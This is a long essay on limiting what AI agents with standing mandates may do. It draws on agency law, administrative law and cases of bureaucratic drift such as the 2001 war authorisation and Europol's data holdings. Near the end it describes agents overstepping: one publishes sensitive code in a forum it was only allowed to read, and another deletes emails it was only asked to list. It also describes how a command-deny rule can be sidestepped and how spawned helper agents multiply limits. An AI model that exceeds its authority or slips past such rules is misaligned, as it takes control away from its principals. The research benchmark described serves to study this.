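# Limiting the authority of AI agents that hold standing mandates and ask for wider permissions

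## Standing mandates, permissions and the law of delegated power

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Its principal is whoever it acts for, and a standing mandate is the principal's grant of authority for repeated future acts, in force until it expires or the principal withdraws it. Such mandates existed long before AI agents. Companies give them to treasurers, landlords to letting managers, and legislatures to public agencies, such as medicines regulators and bank supervisors, which hold only the powers a statute gives them. All these delegates sooner or later meet a case that their principal did not foresee, and someone must then decide whether the delegate may act in it.

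Suppose a small wholesaler has an agent pay its suppliers. In January, the firm gives it a mandate to read the invoices mailbox, match each invoice to an order and pay those under $2,000. In February, a supplier asks for payment into a new bank account. In April, another offers a discount for prepaying a year's supplies, at a total of $1,900. In June, an invoice arrives with no matching order, though everyone in the office knows the goods came. Checking the warehouse system would quickly settle the matter, but the agent cannot open it. Each case falls slightly outside the January mandate. If the agent handled them all, even sensibly, by autumn it would be doing a job that nobody at the firm had decided to give it. Scope creep is this kind of growth in what a delegate does or may do, without a deliberate decision to enlarge the mandate. It can happen because the agent oversteps, because its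 users loosen the rules to save themselves trouble, or because the agent asks for wider permissions and gets them.

Agents with working lives of this length are now an ordinary product. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents that run indefinitely. They sleep most of the time, wake when a message or timer gives them work, and save a record of what happened before sleeping again. The guide lists permissions as one of the five core parts of such a system, along with an inbox for events, timers, memory and an outbox. Cloudflare, which sells hosting for agents, describes them as existing continuously and running intermittently, so that if 10,000 agents are each active one per cent of the time, about 100 are at work at any moment. This matters for the mandate because permissions can stay in place while the agent sleeps. *Always-On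 Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists permissions, credentials, commitments and memories among the stored records on which an agent's later behaviour depends. A permission given in February for one awkward invoice may still be there in October, when nobody remembers the invoice.

### How permissions work

A language model produces text and cannot by itself move money or delete a file. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, which is a program that does something such as send an email or query a database. Other software carries out the request or refuses it. A permission is one kind of action that this software lets the agent take on one resource.

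Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a convenient example because its permission rules are public and unusually detailed. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking, an ask rule makes the software stop and ask the user, and a deny rule blocks the action. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A user who has denied every command to Amazon's cloud service therefore cannot make an exception by allowing one harmless command that lists files.

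When the software pauses for approval, it shows the user the proposed command, and the user can answer yes, no, or yes with an instruction not to ask again. For a shell command, the last answer adds an allow rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to every later session in the same project. Permission to change files lapses when the session ends. The lasting rule creates a smaller version of the wholesaler's difficulty, because a person who is busy with one task makes a lasting grant with one keystroke. Anthropic limits the harm by offering the lasting option only when the prompt can show the user everything that option would allow.

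The software applies these rules without the model's involvement. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts but don't change what the software permits. A sandbox separately limits what an action can reach once it runs, whether or not the action needed approval.

Services outside the agent's own computer, such as a bank or a mail server, require a credential (a password, key or digital token) to prove that the caller may use them. Whoever holds a credential can usually do everything it permits, which is a reason not to give it to the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several designs that withhold it. In one, the user approves a description of an operation in a standard format, and a custodian that holds the credential checks the approval and performs the matching operation itself. The wholesaler's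 agent would then never have the bank password. It would submit a request to pay a named supplier $1,740, and the custodian would either make that exact payment or make none.

Checking an agent's authority only once, when it receives its credentials, takes little effort but assumes that someone already knows what the agent will do. Zhou and Zhang point out that nobody knows this, since an agent often discovers a resource or picks a different tool only after seeing intermediate results. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, therefore place the decision at each tool call. If the software cannot establish that a call is authorised, for instance because the network is down, it should refuse by default, as Bucci and Lu recommend in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the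 Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group.

### Authority, capability and permission

Authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, and capability is what the agent is technically able to do. Among people, rules, professional norms and the knowledge that they may have to answer for their actions keep the two separate. Bucci and Lu observe that in automated systems only explicit design does this. Without working controls, systems act up to the limit of their capability.

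A permission can also differ from authority. Credentials and access rules are simplified records of a grant. They can show that a system may perform a class of actions but omit the purposes and conditions the principal had in mind. The wholesaler's agent has permission to make payments under $2,000, which covers the $1,900 prepayment, but no spending limit can settle whether the agent has authority to prepay. Surapani and colleagues likewise note that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a particular request. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a document that an agent may read but has no authority to send to anyone.

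Ordinary language widens the gap. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the instruction "Handle my travel" doesn't specify a spending limit, whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable, or who may see the traveller's identity documents. It proposes turning such instructions into terms a machine can enforce: named resources, permitted operations, limits of value and time, conditions for renewal, and a list of acts that need approval. This narrows the gap considerably but does not close it, because the person drawing up the terms is guessing at future cases, just as the wholesaler was in January.

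A permission may also be defective because the person who granted it had no authority to do so. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal registry for AI agents, notes that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. If a warehouse clerk answers "don't ask again" to a request about payments, the software will record an approval like any other, even though the clerk never had the power to spend the firm's money.

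Even a well-built permission system leaves open whether an act was within the authority the principal granted. Two bodies of law have long dealt with that question, and they take opposite approaches to it.

### Private agency law and administrative law

Private agency law governs people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and employees who sign contracts. Lawyers call such a person an agent, but here "representative" means the person and "agent" means the software. A representative's actual authority comes from what the principal has indicated, in words or otherwise, and it includes implied authority, since no principal can spell out every step. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an employer who hands an assistant an urgent document, tells him to get it to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the telephone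 before he can ask anything. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over others at $100 and $75. He probably had implied authority to do so, because the test is what a representative reasonably understands his authority to be when he acts, and the employer had stressed urgency and had not mentioned cost. The answer would change if she had set a limit of $100. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a representative who spends $150 against such a limit may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

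Implied authority can extend somewhat beyond the task expressly assigned. Desai and Riedl cite a 1999 federal case from Texas in which authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

Apparent authority exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the representative has authority, even if the principal has privately told the representative otherwise. A firm that has let its clerk sign orders for years is still bound by an order the clerk signs a week after being privately told to stop. Desai and Riedl explain that without this protection for third parties, principals could keep the profitable bargains and repudiate the rest, and nobody would deal with a representative.

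Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the law of authority to an AI agent whose user tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction does not specify which platform the agent may use, what it may sell or how it may advertise. A human representative given this instruction would have to interpret it reasonably, based on what the principal wanted, and would sometimes have a duty to ask for clarification. Kolt concludes that authority under this law is a continuing process of interpretation between the two parties, and expects something similar to develop with AI agents.

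This is awkward for standing mandates, because what a representative can reasonably believe depends partly on past dealings. If the wholesaler let February's change of bank account go through without comment, a human bookkeeper would have better grounds for treating the next change as part of the job, and still better grounds for the one after. Private agency law thus gives some legal effect to the gradual widening of a mandate.

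The first question in administrative law is whether anyone granted the power at all. A public agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, and an act beyond them is ultra vires, which makes it unlawful even if it was useful. Long practice does not make such an act lawful. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had a statutory power to suspend trading in a company's shares summarily for up to ten days. The Commission had been issuing these orders consecutively, in one case for more than a year. It cited its settled practice and the need to protect investors, but the Court held that neither gave it a power that Congress had not granted.

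The difference is one of degree, because courts also read a statute as carrying whatever is reasonably incidental to the powers in it, which is similar to implied authority. But they judge what is incidental from the statute, and a public agency's own belief about its powers, or its staff's habits, cannot add to them. American law also constrains the grant itself. Congress has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the public agency, and on questions of great importance the clear statement rule leads courts to look for the power in plain words. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes the growth of the clear statement rule as a new way for courts to review the authority of public agencies.

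The two approaches treat the wholesaler's prepayment differently. Under private agency law, a human bookkeeper could argue that it saved money, stayed under the limit and was what a sensible person in the job would do. That argument fails under the administrative rule because the mandate covers only invoices that match an order, and a year's prepayment falls outside it even if it saves money. The firm can still choose to grant the power to make such payments.

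Neither answer is right for everything an agent does. An agent that had to ask which courier to use would hardly be useful, and Kolt notes that requests for clarification take up the principal's time and reduce the value of delegating. It therefore seems sensible to let an agent infer how to exercise the powers it has, but not to infer new ones. The line between the two can be blurred. In the chicken-plant case, housing the workers was arguably a means of hiring them and arguably a different business. Still, under the administrative rule, a delegate's authority does not grow when its excesses are repeatedly tolerated. A standing mandate badly needs this property, which private agency law lacks.

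### Caputo's five lessons

In a short workshop paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws five lessons for AI from American administrative law. He starts from the premise that legislatures and courts oversee agencies that know more than they do and may stray from their original purpose. People who rely on capable AI systems are in roughly the same position.

Caputo argues that overseers can manage the trade-off between a delegate's usefulness and its fidelity. Congress and the courts lose the benefit of a public agency's expertise if they interfere too much, but they let the agency set its own aims if they interfere too little. The balance can also change. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to public agencies' interpretations of the statutes that empower them because, in Caputo's account, it thought deference gave them too much autonomy with too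 little oversight. He also argues that delegation should be for specific and limited purposes, and that some matters should perhaps not be delegated at all. He suggests that humans should set the thresholds for critical risks, or at least instruct any AI that sets them and oversee it closely.

The third lesson is that procedure can make up for an overseer's lack of understanding. A judge who cannot tell whether a pollution standard is correct can still check whether the public agency gave reasons, whether it considered the whole record, and whether those were its real reasons or were invented afterwards. Caputo thinks AI might do even better here than officials, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings and its written reasoning. Kolt is more doubtful, and describes how to find out what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports that accurately as an open scientific question.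 If he is right, an agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence than the analogy suggests. It would be imprudent to grant a request for wider permissions based only on the agent's explanation.

Caputo's fourth lesson is that public participation improves decisions and makes them more legitimate. American public agencies must announce most new rules in advance and take comments, and the people affected often know things the officials do not. The last lesson is that people can be too cautious about delegating, since relying on someone more competent is often wise, and Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely to do the work it now delegates.

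Caputo, however, asks when people should delegate the governance of AI to AI systems. His examples are setting the thresholds at which a company must run full risk evaluations, distributing the effort of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and allocating computing power among users. In each example, people decide whether to hand over a task. When an agent widens its own permissions, people have already handed over the task, and the delegate is the one pushing for more. The delegate may also be the party best informed about what the extra permission would open up. The lessons about limited purposes and about reasons apply fairly directly to that situation. The case for relying on expertise applies less well, because competence at a task is not evidence of a right to enlarge it.

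Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. He says that administrative law does not fit the problems of AI governance in many areas, and notes that the Supreme Court is reconsidering basic parts of the doctrine. He leaves turning the lessons into rules of decision to later work.

### Where the comparison fails

Administrative law relies on public agencies being slow, because a court can review a rule months after its adoption and often still prevent most of the harm. An AI agent can send several thousand payments between Friday evening and Monday morning. Kolt quotes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete, and he doubts for similar reasons that conventional monitoring and enforcement will be enough for AI agents. Control of agents therefore has to rely more on checks beforehand and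 less on review afterwards. Speed also makes totals matter as much as single acts, because a $2,000 limit on each payment would still allow a thousand payments of $1,900. Surapani and colleagues count the lack of limits on such accumulation among the main gaps in existing systems.

A statute sets up one public agency, with one head and one budget, but an AI agent can copy itself or start other agents. Kolt mentions AutoGPT, an early and rudimentary agent that could create further agents to help with its tasks, and Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent to include any copy it makes of itself. If the wholesaler's limit applies to each agent separately, an agent that starts ten helpers has eleven limits. Limits must therefore apply to the mandate as a whole, including every copy and helper working under it. Some systems that Zhou and Zhang survey do part of this with credentials whose scope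 can shrink but never grow when one agent passes them to another. Withdrawing a mandate is harder, because a helper may carry on with its work after the agent that started it has changed its plan, so the principal must be able to stop the helpers too.

An AI agent's limits can be enforced mechanically, and this is the difference that favours its principal. A court that finds a public agency has exceeded its powers can only set the act aside afterwards, if it can still be undone, whereas a permission system can refuse the act before it happens. Desai and Riedl regard this as arguably a stronger discipline than the law has over human representatives, because an agent that shops online, for example, can do nothing unless the seller's own system works with it. A principal who can block a prohibited act in advance should do so rather than rely on a written prohibition and hope to catch breaches.

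This approach is limited because software enforces only what people manage to write down. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks the command for sending code to a shared server does not block the same command with an extra option in the middle, and Anthropic tells users that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. A mandate's purpose is even harder to write down than a command. The permission system should limit resources, operations and amounts, but someone still has to judge whether a permitted act served the mandate's purpose.

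Legal sanctions work on officials and human representatives because they want to keep their jobs and money. Desai and Riedl point out that software is not aware of penalties in this way, and they warn against treating the negative scores a model receives in training as punishment. An agent also has no money, so it can't be made to repay a $50 overspend as the bookkeeper can. Revoking an agent's permission prevents the next excess but should not be expected to deter it. Penalties have to fall on people who can respond to them, such as the company that deploys the agent or the manager who approved its request without reading it. Duties that depend on a delegate's conscience or fear also need some other support. For example, a human representative must tell the principal about his own breaches but may well not do so. When the delegate is an agent, the surrounding software can record every call,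 so that disclosure does not depend on the agent.

The remaining difference is in who the principal is. A legislature delegates public power over people who cannot opt out, and much of administrative law exists to protect them. A private firm is mostly delegating control of its own money and data. It can give a foolishly broad mandate, and private law generally lets it adopt an unauthorised act afterwards and treat it as authorised from the start. The wholesaler therefore does not have to follow the strict rule about ungranted powers, but may choose to in order to keep control of the mandate. Public notice and comment mostly do not apply either, although customers, suppliers and employees whose data or contracts the agent handles still have their own claims, which the principal cannot waive for them. Where the principal is a government department, the public's claims apply in full. Blycha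 and colleagues point to Robodebt, an Australian government scheme in which automated decisions did harm at scale without adequate legal control.

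## How far public agencies drift from their mandates

Political scientists say a public agency drifts when its conduct departs from what the legislature intended in passing its statute. Drift includes scope creep, but also doing less than the legislature wanted or using the same powers to pursue a different goal. Legislatures expect some drift whenever they delegate.

The volume of rules is part of the reason. US agencies finalised more than 2,800 rules in 2013, as de Figueiredo and Stiglitz report in *Democratic Rulemaking* (2015), while Congress passed only 482 public laws in 2005 and 2006 combined. Few legislators can follow what the agencies do with those rules, and the officials, as Caputo noted, know more than their overseers. That superior knowledge does no harm by itself, and an agency that shares its legislature's aims can safely have it. *The Political Economy of Law*, by the political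 economists McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (writing jointly as McNollgast), gives three conditions that must all hold before an overseer loses by delegating: the delegate can act without first getting the overseer's informed consent, the two want different things, and the overseer cannot reverse the act without effort or loss.

### The model of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast

A legislature often can't meet the third condition by passing a new statute, and McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained why in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). Two years earlier they had argued that administrative procedures steer a public agency towards the wishes of the coalition that passed its statute, without the coalition's members having to watch it. That argument assumed that the members agree with one another. In the later article they drop this assumption and conclude that the members' disagreements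 protect the agency.

A numerical example shows how. Suppose pollution policy runs from 0 (no control) to 100 (the strictest control possible). The House of Representatives wants 40, the Senate 55 and the president 70, and each prefers policies closer to its own figure. Policy is now at 10. A new statute needs the consent of all three, because the example, like the paper, ignores the power of Congress to override a veto. After bargaining, they settle on 50 and give the job to a public agency whose officials would like 80.

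If the agency implements 70, the House and Senate both want to bring policy back to 50, but the president vetoes the correction because 70 is exactly what he wants. Corrections also fail anywhere else between 40 and 70, since every move within that range takes policy further from what at least one of the three wants. If the agency goes to 80, all three want something lower. The president will accept nothing below 60, which is as far from his 70 as 80 is, and the three have no reason to stop above 70, so the new statute lands somewhere between 60 and 70. Officials who foresee this will choose 70 in the first place. That moves policy 20 points from the bargain, and although everyone can see the change, no statute correcting it can pass.

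The original article uses two dimensions, the strictness of pollution control and how far the policy favours established plants over new ones. With two dimensions, the agency's departure can also change which legislators form a majority. In a legislature of three members, where one controls which bills come to a vote, it can give that member a different partner. The first coalition then breaks up, and one of its members may end up worse off than under the original bargain, even after the legislature has responded. McCubbins and colleagues conclude that legislators who dislike uncertainty will prefer to constrain the agency beforehand. They can write detailed instructions or, if they don't yet know what to require, make the agency move slowly and in public, so that objectors can act before the new policy has supporters of its own.

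In the model, the game is played once, and the authors say that repeated dealings are more complicated. Congress can also cut an agency's budget, forbid spending on a particular rule, or call the agency's head to repeated unpleasant hearings. The president can dismiss many agency heads without anyone's approval. In the example, drift down to 40 would be much less secure than drift up to 70, because the president can act against it without a statute.

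Outsiders can also narrow the range. McNollgast describe a group that wants what the legislators who wrote the statute wanted and has a right to challenge the agency. If a successful challenge would restore policy to 50, but is worth the burden to the group only when policy has drifted more than eight points, the agency can go to 58 but not to 70. An agency that judges this limit correctly never faces a challenge. A principal who takes the absence of complaints as a sign that a mandate is working could therefore miss a steady eight points of drift.

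A legislature's membership and aims also change after it delegates, as Horn and Shepsle pointed out in 1989, and political scientists now call the result coalitional drift. *A Race for the Regs* explains that a new majority need not repeal the old statute, since it can more easily use oversight and budgets to change how the agency implements it. If an election moves the House's position to 65, the Senate's to 72 and the president's to 80, agency officials who wanted 80 may now get it with the president's approval, even though those who enacted the statute agreed on 50. The two kinds of drift call for opposing remedies, because close control by current politicians lets them pull the agency away from the statute, while strong protection from them gives the agency's officials more room to pursue their own aims.

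How far this applies to a private mandate depends on who can change the mandate. If the wholesaler's owner alone decides, she can narrow her agent's mandate in an afternoon, and there is no gridlock. But if the finance manager and the sales manager must both agree, and the sales manager has come to like the discounts for prepaying, the prepayments are as hard to reverse as a policy of 70 is in the model. A new finance manager would be enough to cause coalitional drift.

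### What studies of responsiveness measure

The best-known test of whether American public agencies follow political control found that they do. *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman, 1991) tracked the output of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations, looking for changes after politicians used a tool of control such as a new appointment, a budget change or a reorganisation. All seven responded. Appointments had the strongest effect, and budgets, legislation and signals from Congress mattered less.

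This is good evidence that politicians can steer the bureaucracy. It is weaker evidence that agencies keep to their original mandates, because the study measured how agencies respond to their current overseers, and the politicians steering them in 1981 had mostly not written the statutes. An agency that enforces less after a new president replaces its head is responsive in Wood and Waterman's sense, but it may also be an example of what Horn and Shepsle describe.

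Another approach is to measure how far officials' views lie from those of politicians. Clinton, Bertelli and colleagues (2011), in *Separated Powers in the United States*, sent a survey to 7,448 federal executives in the winter of 2007–08, and a third replied. It asked how they would have voted on 14 questions that came before the House or Senate in 2006. Because members of Congress had voted on the same questions, and President Bush had taken public positions on many votes, the researchers could place everyone on one scale, with higher scores more conservative. Bush scored 0.85. The median political appointee scored 0.30 and the median career official −0.05, compared with medians of 0.34 for the House and 0.22 for the Senate. The average for an agency almost always fell between the two parties' medians. Defence agencies were at the conservative end, and the Environmental Protection Agency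 (EPA) and the National Labor Relations Board were among the most liberal.

These scores give a rough idea of how far agencies could drift. If each chamber wanted what its median member wanted, no correcting statute could have passed for any policy between 0.22 and 0.85, which is a wide range. An agency that followed the median appointee's preferences would have been inside that range. The median career official's preferences fell outside it, and an agency that followed them could have held policy no further left than 0.22. This calculation is only illustrative. Clinton and colleagues avoided asking respondents about their own agencies because they feared strategic answers, and they warn that the scores do not show what officials would do with power. The survey measures a difference in aims, which is one precondition of drift.

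Clinton and colleagues describe a theory by Gailmard and Patty in which Congress gives an agency more discretion as their views diverge, up to a point. In this theory, experts could earn more in private employment but stay in government because they can influence policy, so Congress knowingly accepts some of the drift to keep their expertise.

Later work has linked differences in outlook to conduct. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and compared the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and of the other. Under the other party's president, the contracts they oversaw had cost overruns about 8 per cent higher relative to the average. Spenkuch and his colleagues attribute this to lower morale. These officers departed from what the government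 wants by doing their assigned job less well, which has little to do with taking on new ones.

The evidence that procedure keeps an agency close to its statute's intended beneficiaries is mixed. The agency in charge of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, followed the usual notice and comment procedure when it restructured payments to doctors. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* reports that the agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the groups that the legislation was meant to help. This is the opposite of what should happen if such procedures favour the intended beneficiaries, though Congress may still have influenced the outcome in other ways.

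### The 2001 authorisation for the use of military force

On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible. The vote was 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. The 60-word operative sentence covers the nations, organisations or persons that the president "determines" planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. Its stated purpose is to prevent future terrorism against the United States by those parties. It names no country or group and has no end date.

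The White House's first draft is unusually good evidence of what Congress meant to withhold. In it, the White House also asked for power to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression against the United States. Congress left that out and tied the authority to the attacks of 11 September.

The first uses of the authorisation, against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan, plainly fell within its text. Its scope then widened through the phrase "associated forces", which the text does not contain. The Defense Department used the phrase in a 2004 order about detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The Obama administration kept it, federal judges accepted it in detention cases, and Congress wrote it into a law on detention in December 2011. In 2012 the Pentagon's general counsel, Jeh Johnson, defined an associated force as an organised, armed group that had entered the fight alongside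 al-Qaeda and was fighting the United States or its coalition partners. Each step could be defended as a reading of the one before. By the end of 2016 the government was applying the authorisation to al-Shabaab in Somalia, a group that emerged several years after the attacks.

The Islamic State was harder to fit under the 2001 authorisation. It had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, but al-Qaeda's leaders publicly disowned it in February 2014, and the two were fighting each other in Syria. In September 2014 the Obama administration nevertheless relied on the 2001 text for its campaign against the group, arguing that a split between the organisations did not end the authority to fight one of them. In February 2015 Obama sent Congress a separate draft authorisation with a three-year limit. Neither chamber voted on it, and the campaign continued. By May 2016 the Congressional Research Service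 had found 37 public references by presidents to the 2001 authorisation in connection with action in 14 countries, although its count includes detention and support as well as combat.

Attempts to correct this went roughly as the model predicts. An army captain asked a court to decide whether the war against the Islamic State was lawful. In 2016 the judge ruled that he had no standing and that the question was one for the political branches. In 2017 the Senate voted 61 to 36 to set aside a proposal to repeal the authorisation. Had Congress passed a repeal, it would still have needed the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The president, who was the delegate, therefore had a say in whether his own mandate could be narrowed, and the authorisation also let him determine who fell under it.

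The delegate in this case is a president who has some military powers of his own under the Constitution, so it is harder than with an ordinary public agency to say where the granted power stops. Defenders of the practice also point out that Congress kept funding the campaigns. This does show what later members were willing to tolerate, but the Islamic State was still not one of the parties that the members of 2001 had in mind.

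### Europol's data

Europol, the European Union's agency for police cooperation, collects and analyses information that national police forces send it, but makes no arrests. A 2016 regulation allowed it to process personal data only about certain kinds of people, chiefly suspects, convicted offenders, their contacts, victims, witnesses and informants. Europol could hold new data for up to six months to check whether it qualified.

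The police forces then began sending much larger files, such as the full contents of seized phones and computers. Nobody could sort these quickly, and they contained information about many people with no established link to any crime, but Europol kept them. In 2019 its director raised the problem with the European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent authority that oversees EU bodies' use of personal data. The Supervisor opened an inquiry and admonished Europol in September 2020. He found its later improvements insufficient, and on 3 January 2022 he ordered it to sort new data within six months and erase whatever it had not sorted by then. He allowed twelve months for the data it already held, which the *Guardian* put at four petabytes or more.

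Europol replied that investigations often take longer than six months, and that the regulation set no explicit deadline for sorting files of this kind. The European Commission had already proposed changing the regulation in December 2020, and the amended version came into force on 28 June 2022, halfway through the twelve months. It gives Europol 18 months to sort data, extendable to three years, and lets it analyse unsorted data in some investigations. Transitional articles allowed the states and bodies that had supplied the old data to have Europol keep processing it under the new rules. The Supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul those articles, arguing that they retroactively legalised what he had ordered Europol to stop. The court dismissed the action as inadmissible in September 2023.

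Detection worked here, and enforcement worked for a few months, but both depended on the legislature standing by its own earlier rule, and it did not. National governments had supplied the data and wanted the analysis, and the same governments sit in the Council, which adopts EU legislation together with the Parliament. Europol's holdings could outgrow the regulation without any ambition on its part, because its users kept sending it more data. Unlike in the American case, the legislature did eventually vote on the wider power, with the Supervisor's objections in front of it. Even someone who thinks the amendment unwise can accept that, at least for the future, the power was widened deliberately.

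### Agencies that decline power

Both cases are famous because the delegate's conduct moved so far from the mandate. Historians rarely write about agencies that apply their statutes for decades much as the drafters expected. Case studies can therefore show how drift happens, but they provide almost no evidence of how often, and a reader who treats them as a representative sample will overestimate its frequency. None of the statistical studies above measures the share of mandates that widen without a decision to widen them.

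Evidence for the theory that public agencies naturally grow is also weak. Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials try to maximise their budgets. In his model, a bureau knows its true costs and the legislature does not, so the bureau can offer a total amount of service for a total price and obtain more money than the service requires. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, cites a review by Blais and Dion that found only mixed empirical support for this kind of empire-building. In Miller and Moe's model, the main causes of government growth are instead the legislature's choices about how to oversee its bureaus and how to organise itself.

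James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) drew on many cases to argue that public agencies often value autonomy more than size. The Federal Bureau of Investigation under J. Edgar Hoover, for example, resisted taking on drug enforcement, which would have exposed its officers to corruption and risked failures on its record. Gersen argues that such caution may be rational because new territory can bring controversy and conflict with other agencies, and an agency that overreaches risks being reorganised or abolished. He adds that scholars broadly agree they do not know what a typical agency tries to maximise.

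Some agencies have denied having powers that they held. The EPA insisted that it could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it had no authority over tobacco, then claimed that authority in the 1990s and lost in the Supreme Court in 2000. Someone who knew only about the later claim would see a simple case of expansion. An agency that leaves a granted power unused has also drifted from its mandate, but rules against using ungranted powers do not prevent this.

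### Drift and adaptation

To judge whether an agency has drifted, one has to know what the people who wrote its mandate intended, and sometimes they intended nothing definite. McCubbins and colleagues' main example is air pollution. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, courts read it as requiring the government to prevent any significant worsening of air that was already clean. McCubbins and colleagues treat this as an unanticipated policy change that the political branches could not substantially undo. Congress instead tightened the EPA's procedures in 1977, which they interpret as protection against further shocks.

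Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, use a similar dispute to question whether there was always a bargain to depart from. They imagine one faction that insists on protecting clean air without qualification and another that insists on allowing some deterioration. If neither can give way, they may knowingly put both conflicting provisions into the statute and leave the result to the courts, much as someone might take an even chance of $100 over a certain $50. Or they may deliberately say nothing. A court or agency that later picks a side has not departed from the coalition's intention, because the coalition had none on that point. McCubbins and his co-authors are more convincing where the record shows a real compromise, as it does for the limits Congress put on the 2001 authorisation, but often the record shows none. A small firm's mandate can have the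 same defect if two partners with different ideas about prepayment settled on vague wording to get it signed.

Galvin and Hacker (2020) use "policy drift" in almost the opposite sense, for what happens when nobody updates a policy and its effects change with the world around it. *Litigating Policy Drift* gives the example of a minimum wage fixed in dollars, which loses value with every year of inflation. An agency that keeps doing exactly what it did at the start may therefore end up far from the purpose of its statute. *Litigating Policy Drift* also describes the Supreme Court as an agent of policy drift when it curtails officials' discretion. In the model that Callander and Krehbiel presented to Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy*, delegating to an autonomous agency allows policy to keep up with change when the legislature needs a large majority to act.

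Freeman and Spence defended such adaptation in *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014). They argued that Congress had become too polarised to update its statutes often, which left agencies to fit old powers to new problems. Their two main cases are the EPA's regulation of greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's modernisation of electricity markets under the Federal Power Act. Michael Herz, reviewing the article in the online law journal Jotwell, calls it a theory of the second-best. Freeman and Spence argue that when Congress is too deadlocked to make a change, an agency may have the better democratic claim to make it, particularly on a problem the enacting Congress did not foresee. The usual view is that holding agencies back is more democratic because it leaves change to Congress. They also found that the old statutes did constrain both agencies.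 Their argument is persuasive about the harm of doing nothing, but less so about who should judge that Congress has failed, since an agency that wants a wider power can usually find some evidence of deadlock.

Herz's own example turned out better. An 1899 act prohibited dumping refuse in navigable waters, and for two-thirds of a century the government used it to keep shipping channels clear. In 1970 President Nixon based a national system of water pollution permits on it. This was a large drift from the act's original purpose, but most people would now call it sensible. Congress replaced the system with the Clean Water Act of 1972, which set up a permit programme designed to control pollution.

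Nixon's permits, Europol's files and the campaign against the Islamic State all had capable defenders who thought them necessary, so usefulness does not distinguish them. The clearer difference is whether anyone with the power to enlarge the mandate did so, and how soon. Congress took two years to act on water pollution. The EU legislature acted after the EU's data protection supervisor had found Europol in breach. Obama asked Congress for authority against the Islamic State after the campaign had begun, got no answer, and continued it.

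## How AI agents exceed their permissions and gather new ones

The war powers of 2001 and Europol's data holdings took years to outgrow their mandates. An AI agent's work can outgrow its mandate much faster, in three ways. The agent may act outside its authority. People may widen its permissions, sometimes because the agent asked them to. Or the agent or its task may change while its permissions stay the same, so that an old permission covers acts nobody had in mind. Researchers have measured overstepping in laboratory tests, and Anthropic has published data on how its users loosen the rules. There is less evidence on permissions that stay in place after circumstances change, and it consists mostly of argument, simulation and a collection of incidents.

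### Acting outside the mandate

Most safety tests of agents look for harm, such as a leaked password or a deleted database. If a user asks an agent which emails she could delete and the agent deletes them, these tests find nothing wrong as long as the emails were all junk. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark designed to detect when agents do more than the user authorized, even if no harm results.

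The paper starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. For each, it records the instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and the specific acts the user had not authorised. In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why some code will not compile and to consult a forum about it. The agent may read the forum but not post there. In the run the paper describes, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix.

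The researchers turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks in ten fields, from travel to healthcare, by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. They ran each task on four models: GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google and GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model ran at a low and a high setting for how much it reasons before acting, in each of three software frameworks that turn a model into an agent, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The test environment deliberately left the forbidden acts possible, just as the wholesaler's software allows a prepayment that the agent has no authority to make. A simulated user spoke only to answer the agent's questions. Another model judged the runs, and its verdicts on overstepping matched a human's in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

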